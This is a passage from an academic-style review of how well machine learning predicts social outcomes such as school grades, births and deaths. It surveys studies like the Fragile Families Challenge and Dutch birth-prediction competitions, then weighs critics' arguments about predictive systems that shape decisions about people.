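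*Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that evaluators should treat a deployed model as a change of policy and measure its effect on outcomes, by experiment where possible. Its examples show that the effect can't be assumed. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early warning system for school dropout suggested little or no effect. Studies like these directly measure how predictions change outcomes, but each result applies to one place, one period and one way of using the predictions.

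Recent work on performative prediction has relaxed some of the original conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data distribution depend on a model's predictions instead of its parameters. This is more realistic because borrowers respond to the rate they are offered, not to a network's weights. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, retrain on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one and reach a stable model in a wider class of problems. This works for the school whose dropout rate swung between 0.6 and 0. A model trained on both years together predicts 0.3, and the dropout rate that follows from that prediction is also 0.3.

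Finding the optimal model is harder than finding a stable one, because the modeller has to know or learn how outcomes respond to untried models. *Outside the Echo Chamber* identifies conditions under which the loss still has a single valley, so standard methods can find its lowest point. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025), a survey, compares performative prediction with models of strategic behaviour, which specify what people want. Performative prediction assumes only that a small change in the predictive model has a limited effect on the data.

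Perdomo and colleagues still assume that the rule D is fixed, so using the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution, and that the cases in each round are independent draws from it. This fits a bank whose new applicants know nothing about earlier ones, but not Hacking's looping effect, in which people remember how others have classified them. For example, a pupil who has been called "at risk" for two years may respond differently to the same prediction in the third.

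## How well social outcomes can be predicted

A school that labels a pupil "at risk" may change that pupil's life whether or not the prediction is accurate. Several large studies have measured the accuracy of such predictions. Most found it was low, and complicated models usually did little better than very simple ones.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, reported the results of a 2017 competition called the Fragile Families Challenge. It used data from a study that follows thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000, many of them to unmarried parents. Entrants received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age 9. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance,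 the household's material hardship, any eviction, and whether the main caregiver had lost a job or taken part in job training. The organisers revealed the outcomes for half the families and kept the rest for scoring. 160 teams submitted valid predictions.

The organisers scored each entry by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of predicting the average for everybody)

A perfect entry has an R² of 1, and an entry no better than predicting the average scores 0. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Because R² uses squared errors, the typical error at a score of 0.2 is only about 11 per cent smaller than when predicting the average.

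The organisers also fitted a regression with four variables: the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education at the child's birth, and the outcome itself, or something close to it, when the child was 9. This regression did only slightly worse than the best entries and beat many of the others. The teams had used very different methods, yet even the two most dissimilar entries made predictions that were closer to each other than the best entry's predictions were to the truth. The entries mostly failed on the same families, such as those of children with unusually high or low grades.

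A low R² can understate a model's usefulness when the outcome is rare. In the training data, 6 per cent of families had faced eviction, while 21 per cent of caregivers had lost a job. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives such differences as one reason why R² is hard to compare across the Challenge's yes/no outcomes. A model that divided families into two halves, one with no evictions and one with a rate of 12 per cent, would be very useful to a housing charity, but its R² would be only 0.06. The best eviction model may therefore have been more useful than its score suggests. Its small gain over four variables is harder to explain by the rarity of eviction.

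### 484 outcomes from the same survey

Six outcomes are too few to show whether the organisers happened to choose hard ones. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same survey to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, ranging from eating breakfast to household income. They started with all 1,616 variables in the main file for that age, added 43 constructed measures and removed 1,175 that made poor targets, such as questions that only some families had to answer.

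Cantrell and colleagues had over 15,000 features from the years up to age 9. For each outcome, they tried as many as 15,160 models, using up to 340 combinations of scaling, feature selection and learning method, with various settings. With so many candidates, a model may get the best score on a test set by chance. They therefore used cross-validation with five parts and chose each model without using the part on which it was scored.

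The median R² was 0.03. For 31 per cent of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everybody.

They also measured skill, an idea from weather forecasting, where a complex forecast should at least beat the guess that tomorrow will be like today. Skill here is the R² of the chosen model minus the R² of a regression on a single feature, which a program picked for its linear association with the outcome. The median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was only 0.06. Skill was negative for 31 per cent of all outcomes (the match with the earlier 31 per cent is a coincidence). This could happen even though the one-feature regression was among the candidates, because the model that looks best on one set of families isn't always best on another.

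| Outcome at age 15 | R² of chosen model | R² of one feature |
|---|---|---|
| Caregiver married to the child's other parent | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Height | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| Body mass index | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Skin colour, as rated by the interviewer | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Household income | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Number of the caregiver's other children at home | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Asthma diagnosis | 0.46 | 0.45 |

Most outcomes in the table change slowly, so an earlier measurement predicts them well. Height seems to be an exception, with a skill of 0.29, but the single feature chosen for it was the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the R² rose from 0.33 to 0.62, the same as for the chosen model. The full procedure therefore gained almost nothing over a model that used only sex and earlier height.

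Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R² of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the teenager. The difference remained among outcomes with no earlier measurement, so it did not arise only because the survey had asked parents the same questions before.

The results are provisional, because the researchers have used only half the sample, 2,121 families, and are saving the other half for a final check after peer review. They used standard methods and gave each model at most 50 features at a time. But their scores on the five outcomes that both studies covered were close to those of the Challenge's winners, who had worked on each outcome by hand. They did not try TabPFN, the foundation model trained on synthetic tables, and call its likely performance an open question. It suits samples of this size, but researchers would first have to reduce the number of features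 from 15,000.

Liu, Raji and colleagues cite other studies in which predictions from a single variable, or from neighbourhood or district information alone, were competitive with more complex ones.

### Who will have a child

Births should be easier to predict than most of these outcomes, because people plan many births and the records are reliable. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 147 researchers used data up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a new child between 2021 and 2023. The teams first used a household survey that asks about health, values, relationships and plans for children. Twelve teams then used government registers of income, jobs, housing and family ties, which cover nearly 6 million people in that age range.

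The organisers ranked the entries by F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share whom the model identified among people who had a child. Precision is the share who had a child among people whom the model identified.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model that predicts a child for everybody has perfect recall but poor precision, so its F1 is low.

| | Survey | Registers |
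|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | about 4 million |
| Share of people who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Precision of the best model | 91% | 55% |
| Recall of the best model | 66% | 64% |
| F1 of the best model | 0.76 | 0.59 |

Of every 1,000 people in the registers, about 150 had a child. The best model identified 96 of them, missed 54 and wrongly predicted a child for about 79 others.

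The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because F1 tends to be higher when an outcome is more common. If 22 per cent of people in the registers had had a child, the same model, with the same recall and rate of false alarms, would have scored about 0.65. The survey's share of births was too high because of missing answers. The organisers knew the outcome for people who reported a new baby and then left the survey, but not for those who left after reporting no baby, because they might have had one later.

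Sivak and colleagues corrected for this by filling in missing training outcomes from the registers and removing parents from the test group until only 15 per cent of it were parents. The survey model's F1 fell to 0.63, still no worse than the register model's. They also tested both models on the same people from the survey. The average squared error was 0.09 for the survey model and 0.12 for the register model, so having thousands of times more cases did not make up for what the registers lacked.

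They lacked information about people's own plans. A regression on stated intentions alone (whether people expected more children, and how soon) had an F1 of 0.64 on the survey, and only 38 per cent of entries beat it. When the researchers retrained the best model without information about intentions, its F1 fell from 0.76 to 0.65.

Both winning models had F1 scores about three times as high as a regression on age, gender, education, partnership and existing children. This exaggerates the improvement, because the regression predicted a birth only when the probability was above 50 per cent, while the winning register team had tuned its cut-off to maximise F1. The regression therefore identified only 12 per cent of the people in the registers who had a child. The AUC, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, rose from 0.79 to 0.89.

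Both winners combined many decision trees, a well-established method. Two teams tried newer methods on the registers, and both scored 0.57, slightly below the winner's 0.59. One trained a transformer, the kind of network behind language models, on coded life histories. The other fine-tuned a language model on life histories written in plain words, but reported that its score came mainly from a decision-tree prediction the team had inserted into the text.

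### Where the error comes from

Sara McLanahan, who helped to organise the Challenge, told Princeton SPIA (2020) that either luck plays a major role in people's lives or social scientists' theories lack some important variables. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, divide the expected squared error in a way that helps to separate these explanations:

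E[(Y − f̂(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f̂(X) − E(Y | X))²]

The variance term is the irreducible error. The other term is the learning error, which comes from the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for people with the same features. A better method or more cases can reduce only the learning error. Adding features can lower the irreducible error but can also raise the learning error.

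To learn why some predictions were wrong, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the survey, choosing many because the Challenge's best model had predicted their child's grades badly. One child, Bella, lost her father after the last survey that supplied features. Her mother became depressed, and Bella began to struggle at school. Another, Charles, attended school online and spent one term studying in the basement, where he often played video games. The survey asked about his grades for that term, and he reported an average of 1.75 out of 4, while the model had predicted 3.15. No feature recorded by age 9 could have captured these events.

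The survey also did not record other relevant facts that were already true by then. Lola did better than predicted, and her family described an elderly neighbour who had got her ready for school every morning. Hennessey had described her relationship with her mother as "not very close", the lowest option on the form, but they fought physically and her mother sometimes threw her out. Hennessey's grade average was 1.25, against a prediction of 2.71.

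These stories show how errors can arise, but not how much each source of error contributes. The families knew how things had turned out, and it is easy to find a cause afterwards. Another child might lose a father and keep the same grades. The interviews also did not produce a short list of missing questions that would have greatly improved the predictions. The Dutch competition gives clearer evidence that missing features matter, because removing one topic from the survey data made the best model much worse.

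Random measurement error probably explains only a small part of the low scores. If the errors in a feature and a target are unrelated to each other and to the true values, the observed R² of a one-feature regression is the true R² multiplied by both reliabilities. With reliabilities of 0.6, an observed R² of 0.03 implies a true R² of 0.03 / 0.36, or about 0.08. Composite measures, which average out some of the noise in single questions, had a median R² of 0.06 in the study by Cantrell and colleagues, compared with 0.02 for other outcomes, which still leaves most of the variation unexplained. Coarse answers such as Hennessey's are a different problem, because the lost detail is not random noise.

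Having too few cases is a bigger problem in small surveys. The Challenge's training data covered 2,121 families. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even if an expert cut the features to 1,000 and allowed only pairs of them to interact, a linear model would have 500,500 weights to estimate.

In the Dutch registers, by contrast, Sivak and colleagues could vary the number of cases. Their best register model had an F1 of 0.50 when trained on a sample as small as the survey's and 0.59 when trained on about 4 million people. Most of that gain came from the first 100,000. These figures are for one model with about 100 hand-picked features, and a more flexible model might have kept improving with more data. Another experiment provides weak evidence of this. When the researchers gave the survey model the register model's predictions as an extra feature, its F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.68, but only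 when the register model had been trained on the full population. The test group had fewer than 400 people, so part of this rise may be due to chance.

Weak methods are a less likely explanation, because very different methods reached similar scores in all three studies. Combining the Dutch entries brought no improvement, and the five best register models all missed the same 21 per cent of people who had a child. But methods that agree can still share a limitation. The Dutch language model was a small one from 2024, with 8 billion parameters, and limited computing power forced the team to compress each person's records into about three pages. We can infer little from its result about what a leading model of late 2026 could do with the full records.

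### Whether anyone can know the limit

The remaining explanation is chance. It is hard to measure because its effects look the same in the data as those of a missing feature. Births are a rare case where medical research provides estimates of some of the chance involved.

Sivak and colleagues used these estimates to simulate a population in which age, partnership and intentions are the only systematic influences on births. They copied these three characteristics from real survey respondents. In the simulation, everyone with a partner and a wish for a child within three years tries to conceive every month. The program gives each person a random level of fertility and a random age at which fertility ends, then randomly determines whether conception occurs each month and whether the pregnancy leads to a birth. Single people have no children, and people who don't want a child soon have one only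 if their contraception fails.

They then fitted a regression to the simulated births, using the same three characteristics. Its remaining errors came only from the simulated luck, so they used its F1 as an upper limit. That limit depends on how many births come from failed contraception.

| Share of births from failed contraception | Ceiling for the survey | Ceiling for the registers |
|---|---|---|
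| 1% | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 17% (all unplanned births) | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The best survey model fell 0.24 short of a perfect score. On these figures, luck in conception and pregnancy accounts for 0.06 to 0.14 of that gap, or roughly a quarter to three fifths. For the registers, such luck accounts for less than a third of the gap.

The real ceiling could be higher, because some of the fertility differences that the simulation treats as random might show up in genetic data or medical records. It could also be lower, because the simulated people never separate or change their minds. Sivak and colleagues think they have underestimated the role of chance overall, because it also affects jobs, health and finding a partner.

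*Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) used a simulation to study how accurately a forecaster could predict how widely people share a post on Twitter. High accuracy was possible in theory, but only if the system was uniform and the forecaster knew everything about it in advance. Slight uncertainty about the quality of what people were sharing substantially lowered the limit on accuracy.

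Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to any claim that an outcome is unpredictable. In their view, the usual division into reducible and irreducible error hides how much of the "irreducible" part would disappear with better information. They divide a true outcome as follows:

true outcome = current prediction + gain from a better model + gain from measuring the target better + gain from better features + pure chance

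Nobody can observe the last term separately, so nobody can tell how close current predictions are to the limit. Yan and Rahal direct this point particularly at Lundberg and colleagues, who studied families whose outcomes were hard to predict from the information available at the time. Yan and Rahal worry that talk of unpredictability will discourage work on predictions that could prevent harm.

They are right that a low score reflects the features and method used as well as the outcome. Lundberg and colleagues would probably agree, since they define irreducible error relative to the chosen features and say that changing the task can reduce it. But if the limit of prediction can't be known, nobody can be sure that it lies far above today's results. An agency deciding this year whether to use a model also needs to know how accurate the model is with its existing records.

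Their formula also needs a perfect set of features, drawn from a possibly infinite collection. As with the borrowers, a detailed enough description would fit only one person, so the "average" outcome would be whatever happened to that person. How much error counts as chance therefore depends on which features are allowed. A more practical limit is that features are recorded before the outcome. A survey at age 9 cannot record a death that happens when the child is 12, and Yan and Rahal note that predictions become harder as the event gets further away. Even within the three years covered by the Dutch results, the best register model identified fewer of the later births.

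### Studies that report more success

Yan and Rahal believe that new kinds of data are beginning to allow high accuracy, and they cite life2vec, the Danish model that represents lives as sequences of events. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained it on the day-by-day work and health records of Danish residents from 2008 to 2015, then used it to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within the next four years. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023), a preprint of their 2024 paper, concludes that accurate predictions about individuals are possible, contrary to what the Fragile Families Challenge had suggested.

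They scored the model by the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between yes/no predictions and yes/no outcomes, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. After a correction for people whose fate was unknown, life2vec scored 0.41, which was 11 per cent better than the alternatives they tried. The best Dutch models of births scored 0.52 with the registers and 0.72 with the survey, yet Sivak and colleagues call births difficult to predict. The comparison is rough, because the coefficient depends on how common an outcome is and few people die at those ages. Still, the two conclusions seem to differ more because of expectations than because of accuracy.

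A Dutch team trained a transformer similar in design to life2vec on life histories, but it did not beat the decision trees. Such a model may be better suited to predicting early death than births. Savcisens and colleagues found that life2vec predicted better for people with more health events in their records, so signs of existing illness may provide much of its information. They also used life2vec to predict answers to four personality questions, and it did significantly better than a simpler kind of network on two of them.

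Disease is the most promising case. In 2025 Artem Shmatko and colleagues published a model in Nature that processes medical histories much as a language model processes text. They trained it on data from about 400,000 British volunteers and tested it, without retraining, on data from 1.9 million Danes. It predicted the rates of more than 1,000 diseases about as well as existing models designed for single diseases, so the gain is more in breadth than in accuracy. Diseases also have an advantage over school grades as targets, because many develop slowly or follow from earlier diseases.

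People's own words may contain information that survey questions miss. *Large language models predict cognition and education*, a 2025 paper, used language models to predict these two outcomes from essays by people born in Britain in 1958. The models did about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. According to the paper, the results may not carry over to today's pupils, whose education is different.

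Language models have also produced better results with an ordinary survey. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 24-billion-parameter model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German household survey. Given the start of a person's history, the model had to predict the next recorded event, such as a marriage, job change or diagnosis, and the person's age at the time.

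| Model | Right event | Right event and age |
|---|---|---|
| LifeSentence | 61.6% | 35.3% |
| Decision trees (XGBoost) | 58.2% | 15.0% |
| Logistic regression | 52.9% | 8.6% |

The language model was only slightly better than the decision trees at predicting what would happen next, but much better at predicting when. It got both right more than twice as often, though the figure in the paper's abstract is three times.

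This task is easier than the Challenge's in two respects. The test uses only histories with a next event, so the model doesn't have to predict whether one follows, and that event may be just months away. Institutions also fix the order of many events. Military service, for example, almost always ends after it begins, a pattern that the simpler models often missed. Accuracy was lowest between the ages of 20 and 30, when many events come close together. When Liu, Xi and colleagues used the model to predict when a given future event would happen, its predictions were off by 4.2 years on average.

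## How critics say the framing shapes what becomes predictable

LifeSentence could predict marriages, job changes and diagnoses because a German household survey had asked people about them. Nobody could have trained it to predict an event that the survey never recorded. Critics of machine learning argue that describing social life as features and targets also changes which parts of it become predictable.

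### Two meanings of "predictable"

Saying that an outcome has become predictable can mean either that somebody has set it up as a prediction task, with recorded features and a recorded target, or that predictions of it are accurate. The organisers of the Fragile Families Challenge set up eviction as a prediction task, but even the best entry predicted it badly. Conversely, a woman may know that the couple next door are about to separate, although no dataset would let anyone train a model to predict it.

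The critics' argument has four premises:

1. A model can learn only from what somebody has recorded as features and a target.
2. Institutions decide what to record.
3. Practitioners favour targets that their models predict well.
4. People then act on the predictions as if they were facts.

The argument that function fitting shapes which social phenomena become predictable combines premises from different critics. Some of these critics would reject part of it.

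### Records and the people who keep them

Malik states the first premise most directly, arguing that quantitative researchers can explore only the variables that somebody has measured, whereas qualitative researchers have no such limit. For example, if a researcher is interviewing evicted tenants and one says that her landlord gave notice after she complained about mould, the researcher can ask later tenants whether they had complained too. A researcher who trains a model on a court's eviction records can't include complaints as a variable if the court didn't record them.

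The premise is almost true by definition for targets. It holds less strictly for features, because an unrecorded fact may show up indirectly in other columns, as complaints about mould might in a building's repair bills. Language models weaken it further, since they can sort tenants' letters into categories that nobody has labelled. But somebody still has to record the right answers to measure how often a model sorts the letters correctly.

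Malik places this limit at the top of a hierarchy of four decisions that people make, often without noticing, when they choose machine learning.

| Decision | What the modeller gives up or risks |
|---|---|
| Numbers over qualitative research | Loses people's own accounts of what events mean, and relies on proxies |
| Probability models over simulation or other mathematics | Treats the world as fixed entities with properties, and puts the average before the individual |
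| Prediction over explanation | Learns little that is reliable about the underlying process, and is vulnerable to changes and reactions |
| Cross-validation over other tests | May be too optimistic about new cases |

Malik compares the hierarchy to a chain of custody, the unbroken record that makes evidence usable in court. A problem at one level affects everything below it. If the court never recorded tenants' complaints, careful cross-validation can't make up for the omission. The limits apply to using machine learning alone, which Malik calls more a cultural problem among practitioners than an intrinsic one. Experiments or interviews can address many of these limits. Malik thinks machine learning with cross-validation is very likely the right approach for testing a system that sorts cases into an agreed scheme.

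The second premise is also true, but it was true long before machine learning. The first United States census, in 1790, counted free white people, other free people and slaves separately. In 1835 the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet used official records to show that the numbers of crimes and suicides barely changed from year to year. Pardo-Guerra recounts that Quetelet called this a "terrifying regularity". Critics who blame function fitting have to show that the demand for predictions changes what institutions record.

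In *The production of prediction* (2015), the sociologist Adrian Mackenzie asks how machine learning can promise specific predictions in fields as different as retail, finance and security. Mackenzie's answer is generalisation, which includes both accuracy on new cases and the way that techniques such as logistic regression and decision trees work across many settings. Mackenzie argues that generalisation leads to ever larger data infrastructures. The formula Y = f(X) + ε helps explain why the same techniques can be used in so many fields. Nothing in it depends on the subject, so a team that has predicted loan defaults can reuse its code to predict school dropout once it has a table of data on pupils.

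For the book *Machine Learners* (2017), Mackenzie learned the techniques, worked through the manuals and wrote code. The publisher's description, reproduced by the bookseller Eyrolles, presents machine learning as a form of knowledge production and "a strategy of power", an approach that follows the philosopher Michel Foucault. In a review for *Science & Technology Studies*, Klausner explains that Mackenzie emphasises how the techniques multiply things and make them concrete. For example, geneticists, bioinformaticians and their learning algorithms together turned "the genome" into a stable object of research. The book therefore does more than complain that models reduce people to numbers. Klausner admired the technical detail but found the book's suggestions for critical thought vague. She also thought that the book, like the techniques, treated data the same way whether they concerned breast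 cancer or pictures of cats.

Mackenzie's claim about growing infrastructures fits some organisations better than others. A website that earns money from predictions has a reason to log every click. But many tools that make predictions about people sell well because they need no additional data. The article *AI cannot predict the future. But companies keep trying (and failing)* points out that this makes them cheap. A county that buys one to use with its existing files has little reason to record anything new, so its old records determine what it can predict.

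### The hope of doing without theory

Some people hope to avoid these choices by collecting so much data that patterns emerge without any theory. In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2024) calls this the theory-free ideal and traces it to the seventeenth-century philosopher of science Francis Bacon. Francis Galton, a founder of eugenics, also wanted to gather as many facts as possible without a theory that might prejudice the observer.

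Andrews argues that nobody can collect data without making assumptions. Anyone who measures something has already assumed that it exists and that numbers can represent it. They have also decided whether it comes in categories, ranks or quantities, and what to leave out. The resulting data support a scientific conclusion only after somebody has interpreted them. Andrews also argues from the no-free-lunch theorems that assumptions are unavoidable.

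Andrews compares two uses of machine learning in biology. The first is DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. The system looks up related sequences, because two positions that tend to change together may touch in the folded protein. Its designers also wrote a loss function that penalises wrongly oriented parts and impossible chemical bonds. They used theory at every stage, and Andrews considers the result the greatest success of machine learning in science so far.

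The other case concerns gene activity in single cells. Researchers often compress such data from hundreds of thousands of dimensions to two, then interpret the clusters they see in the picture. In 2021 Tara Chari and Lior Pachter forced the same kind of data into the outline of an elephant, which preserved the relevant structure at least as well as the standard pictures did. Andrews calls the standard practice "intuition laundering" because researchers can read their own ideas into the picture and present them as findings.

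This second example has no target, so it illustrates a danger of exploring data rather than of function fitting. It also doesn't show that the theory-free ideal caused the bad practice, which could have spread because the software was convenient.

AlphaFold can predict protein shapes accurately partly because of what biologists chose to put in the public protein databases, so dependence on records is not a flaw in itself. Andrews also rejects the idea that machine learning is fundamentally different from earlier statistics, since both depend on theory. That argument counts against critics who blame function fitting for problems common to all measurement.

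### Which targets survive

The third premise has some support from Guerdan and colleagues' interviews with data scientists, one of whom replaced heart disease with kidney function as the target because it was easier to predict. Such swaps can also make outcomes look more predictable than they are. Suppose a team tries ten targets, and its model has a true AUC of 0.65 on each. Its test sets are small, so the measured AUC varies around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one measured AUC reaches 0.7. The team may keep that target and drop the others, although the model predicts all ten equally well.

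But many targets remain in use without good predictions. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) discusses software that scores job applicants from video interviews or games. As far as Narayanan knows, no vendor has let independent researchers check whether the scores predict job performance. When journalists tested one product, a video's score rose after they digitally added glasses or a bookshelf. Narayanan suspects that employers don't care whether the scores predict performance, because ordinary interviews aren't very effective either, and the software saves money and helps with legal defence.

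If Narayanan is right, the third premise is false for hiring, since employers use these predictions without knowing whether they are accurate. Courts also use the Public Safety Assessment, although it ranks defendants only modestly well. The premise fits research projects that end when the score is weak, but it fits products much less well when buyers don't check them. Whether existing records contain a target seems to matter more widely than how well it can be predicted.

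### When people act on predictions

The Dutch authorities treated an algorithm's predictions of welfare fraud as facts. Wang and colleagues report that the authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents, often using incorrect data, and that the parents had no recourse. The prime minister and his cabinet resigned over the scandal.

Other officials have paid predictions little attention. Liu and colleagues describe a large trial that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool that suggested the employment programme with the best estimated effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored it. The fourth premise therefore depends on how an institution makes its decisions. It holds for the lender Upstart, which says software makes more than three quarters of its loan decisions without human involvement.

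People who act on predictions may change the outcomes, as in Hacking's looping effect. Wang and colleagues cite research in which higher bail increased reoffending, so a judge who sets high bail because of a predicted risk of reoffending may help make the prediction come true.

Together, the premises strongly support the conclusion that records and institutions influence which outcomes people set up as prediction tasks, but they give much weaker support to the conclusion that those outcomes become accurately predictable. Missing records can limit accuracy, as when the Dutch registers left out people's plans for children. But recording an outcome doesn't make it easy to predict, as Cantrell and colleagues found with most of their survey answers.

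### Whose view the function represents

Schindler and colleagues object to the authority people give a fitted function, even one fitted to good records. They draw on the feminist philosopher Donna Haraway, who argued that all knowledge comes from a particular position and called the claim to see everything from nowhere a "God trick". They also cite the decolonial theorist Walter Mignolo, who traced a similar claim to European empires. One of their examples is the Greenwich Meridian, the line from which British navigators measured longitude.

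The formula Y = f(X) + ε leaves out who chose X and Y, where, and why. Schindler and colleagues accept that assuming one universal function may do little harm in physics, but argue that in social science it can lead people to dismiss forms of knowledge that don't fit the function. They call this "epistemic violence", a term from the literary theorist Gayatri Spivak.

Suppose a housing office fits a model of rent arrears to its payment records. Tenants say they fall behind when the government pays their benefits late, but the records don't include those delays. If the staff believe the model has found the objective relationship, they may dismiss the tenants' explanation as anecdote. Malik similarly worries that quantitative research may make people's lived experience seem illegitimate.

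The staff would avoid this mistake if they read the function only as an average for last year's tenants and asked those tenants what it misses. How strong the critique is therefore depends on how many people claim more than that for a function. Schindler and colleagues' own example of the ten words can't show how many do, because nobody in it dismissed anyone's knowledge.

Schindler and colleagues suggest using the Bayesian prior as a remedy. Statisticians already have methods for interviewing experts and turning what they know into starting probabilities. Schindler and colleagues would extend the word "expert" to people whose position lets them know things that others miss. The housing office could ask tenants how strongly they expect late benefits to affect arrears, and build their answers into the prior. But this works only if late benefits have been recorded and included in the model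 as a feature, because a prior expresses beliefs about quantities already in the model.

### Patterns without explanations

Pardo-Guerra's essay *Machine Demons* is about what social scientists can hope for from machine learning. It was published in August 2026 as part of a debate in the journal *Sociologica* titled "Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?" Pardo-Guerra argues that enthusiasts confuse two old ambitions. Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a being, later called Laplace's demon, that knew the position of every particle and could calculate the future exactly. Auguste Comte wanted a science of society that would find regular relationships without looking for ultimate causes.

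According to Pardo-Guerra, machine learning produces regularities like those Comte wanted, but researchers often describe them in causal language closer to Laplace's. For example, a model may predict incarceration rates from neighbourhood characteristics, and a reader may conclude that those characteristics cause incarceration. Comte would have wanted more than such patterns. He thought Quetelet had collected averages without a theory to organise them, and invented the word "sociology" partly to distance himself from Quetelet's work.

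Pardo-Guerra gives three limits that more data and computing power cannot remove:

- Social categories are unstable, because they vary between places and change when people use them.
- Data and claims get their meaning from particular circumstances and from a community that interprets them.
- Information is not knowledge. A pattern becomes knowledge only when a community relates it to what it already accepts.

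A thought experiment illustrates the second limit. A machine that prints random characters will eventually print a revolutionary paper in social science. A social scientist reading it might find it reasonable but would probably not recognise its importance, because a paper becomes revolutionary through a community's response to it. The third limit is based on Claude Shannon's mathematical theory of communication, which measures information without regard to meaning.

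These limits apply more to understanding society than to predicting outcomes. A lender can reduce its losses with a model that explains nothing, as long as conditions stay the same. The third limit also depends heavily on the definition of knowledge. If only a community can produce knowledge, then neither software nor a sociologist can produce it alone.

Pardo-Guerra allows that computational analysis could make a real break with earlier social science, but only under three conditions. It would have to produce new concepts that are useful for theory, instead of measuring old ones such as class. Communities of researchers would need ways to validate its results that didn't merely extend their existing commitments. Researchers would also have to connect the patterns it finds to mechanisms that explain them. Pardo-Guerra judges that social science meets none of these conditions yet.

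### The case against predicting people's futures

The most practical version of the criticism concerns decisions about people. Wang and colleagues use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition excludes face recognition, which doesn't predict the future, and rain forecasting, which doesn't concern a person.

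They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 applications and examined the eight they considered most consequential. For each one, they distinguished the construct from the proxy used as the target. Three of the eight applications are below.

| System | Construct | Proxy | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Child maltreatment | Placement in foster care, or several referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |
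| Navigate, for universities | Dropping out | Varies, for example enrolment until next autumn or graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student help |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Risk of suicide | Whether someone assessed the person as high risk | Whether to request a welfare check |

All three proxies depend partly on what an institution does. Officials decide whether to place a child in foster care, so the Allegheny tool partly predicts their decisions. Facebook's target is an assessment, so it includes the assessors' mistakes. A student who leaves for a year and returns may count as a dropout under one of Navigate's definitions but not another.

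Wang and colleagues read more than 100 papers and selected seven flaws, which they think better engineering can't easily fix:

- An accurate prediction may lead to a bad decision.
- The target may not match the construct.
- The training data may not match the cases the system is used on.
- Social outcomes may be too hard to predict.
- The system may work worse for some groups, and adjusting the algorithm won't remove the causes.
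- People need a way to challenge decisions, but providing a good one uses up the promised savings.
- People may change their behaviour to suit the score.

Their example of the last flaw is a proposal to allocate kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. That would favour younger patients, so someone with failing kidneys would have less reason to look after them, because they would have a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys failed sooner.

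They found that all seven flaws applied to all eight systems, though for some combinations they had only partial or circumstantial evidence, often because the developer had disclosed little. They chose the flaws for their power to challenge developers' claims and the systems for their importance, so the result doesn't show how common the flaws are among the other 39 applications.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people should regard any such system as illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids the flaws. They provide 27 questions that campaigners or developers can use to check a system. Putting the burden of proof on developers is reasonable, because they have the data and make the claims. But the alternative to a model is often a rule or an official's judgement, which may also be untested. A developer who showed that a model treated people better than the existing practice would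 have a good argument for using it, even if it failed some of the questions.

Narayanan, who co-wrote the paper, points out that some objections would remain even if the predictions were accurate and fair to every group. One is that jailing people before trial because of what they might do arguably fails to treat them as responsible for their choices. Narayanan raises this for debate without taking a side.

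### Problems that need only a prediction

In 2015 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues gave the best-known reply to arguments of this kind. They distinguished policy decisions that depend on a causal effect from those that depend on a prediction, which they called prediction policy problems. Someone deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, because they already know what an umbrella does, while someone deciding whether to pay for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. One of their examples of a prediction policy problem was hip and knee replacement, which does little for patients who will soon die of another cause, because they need months to recover before they benefit.

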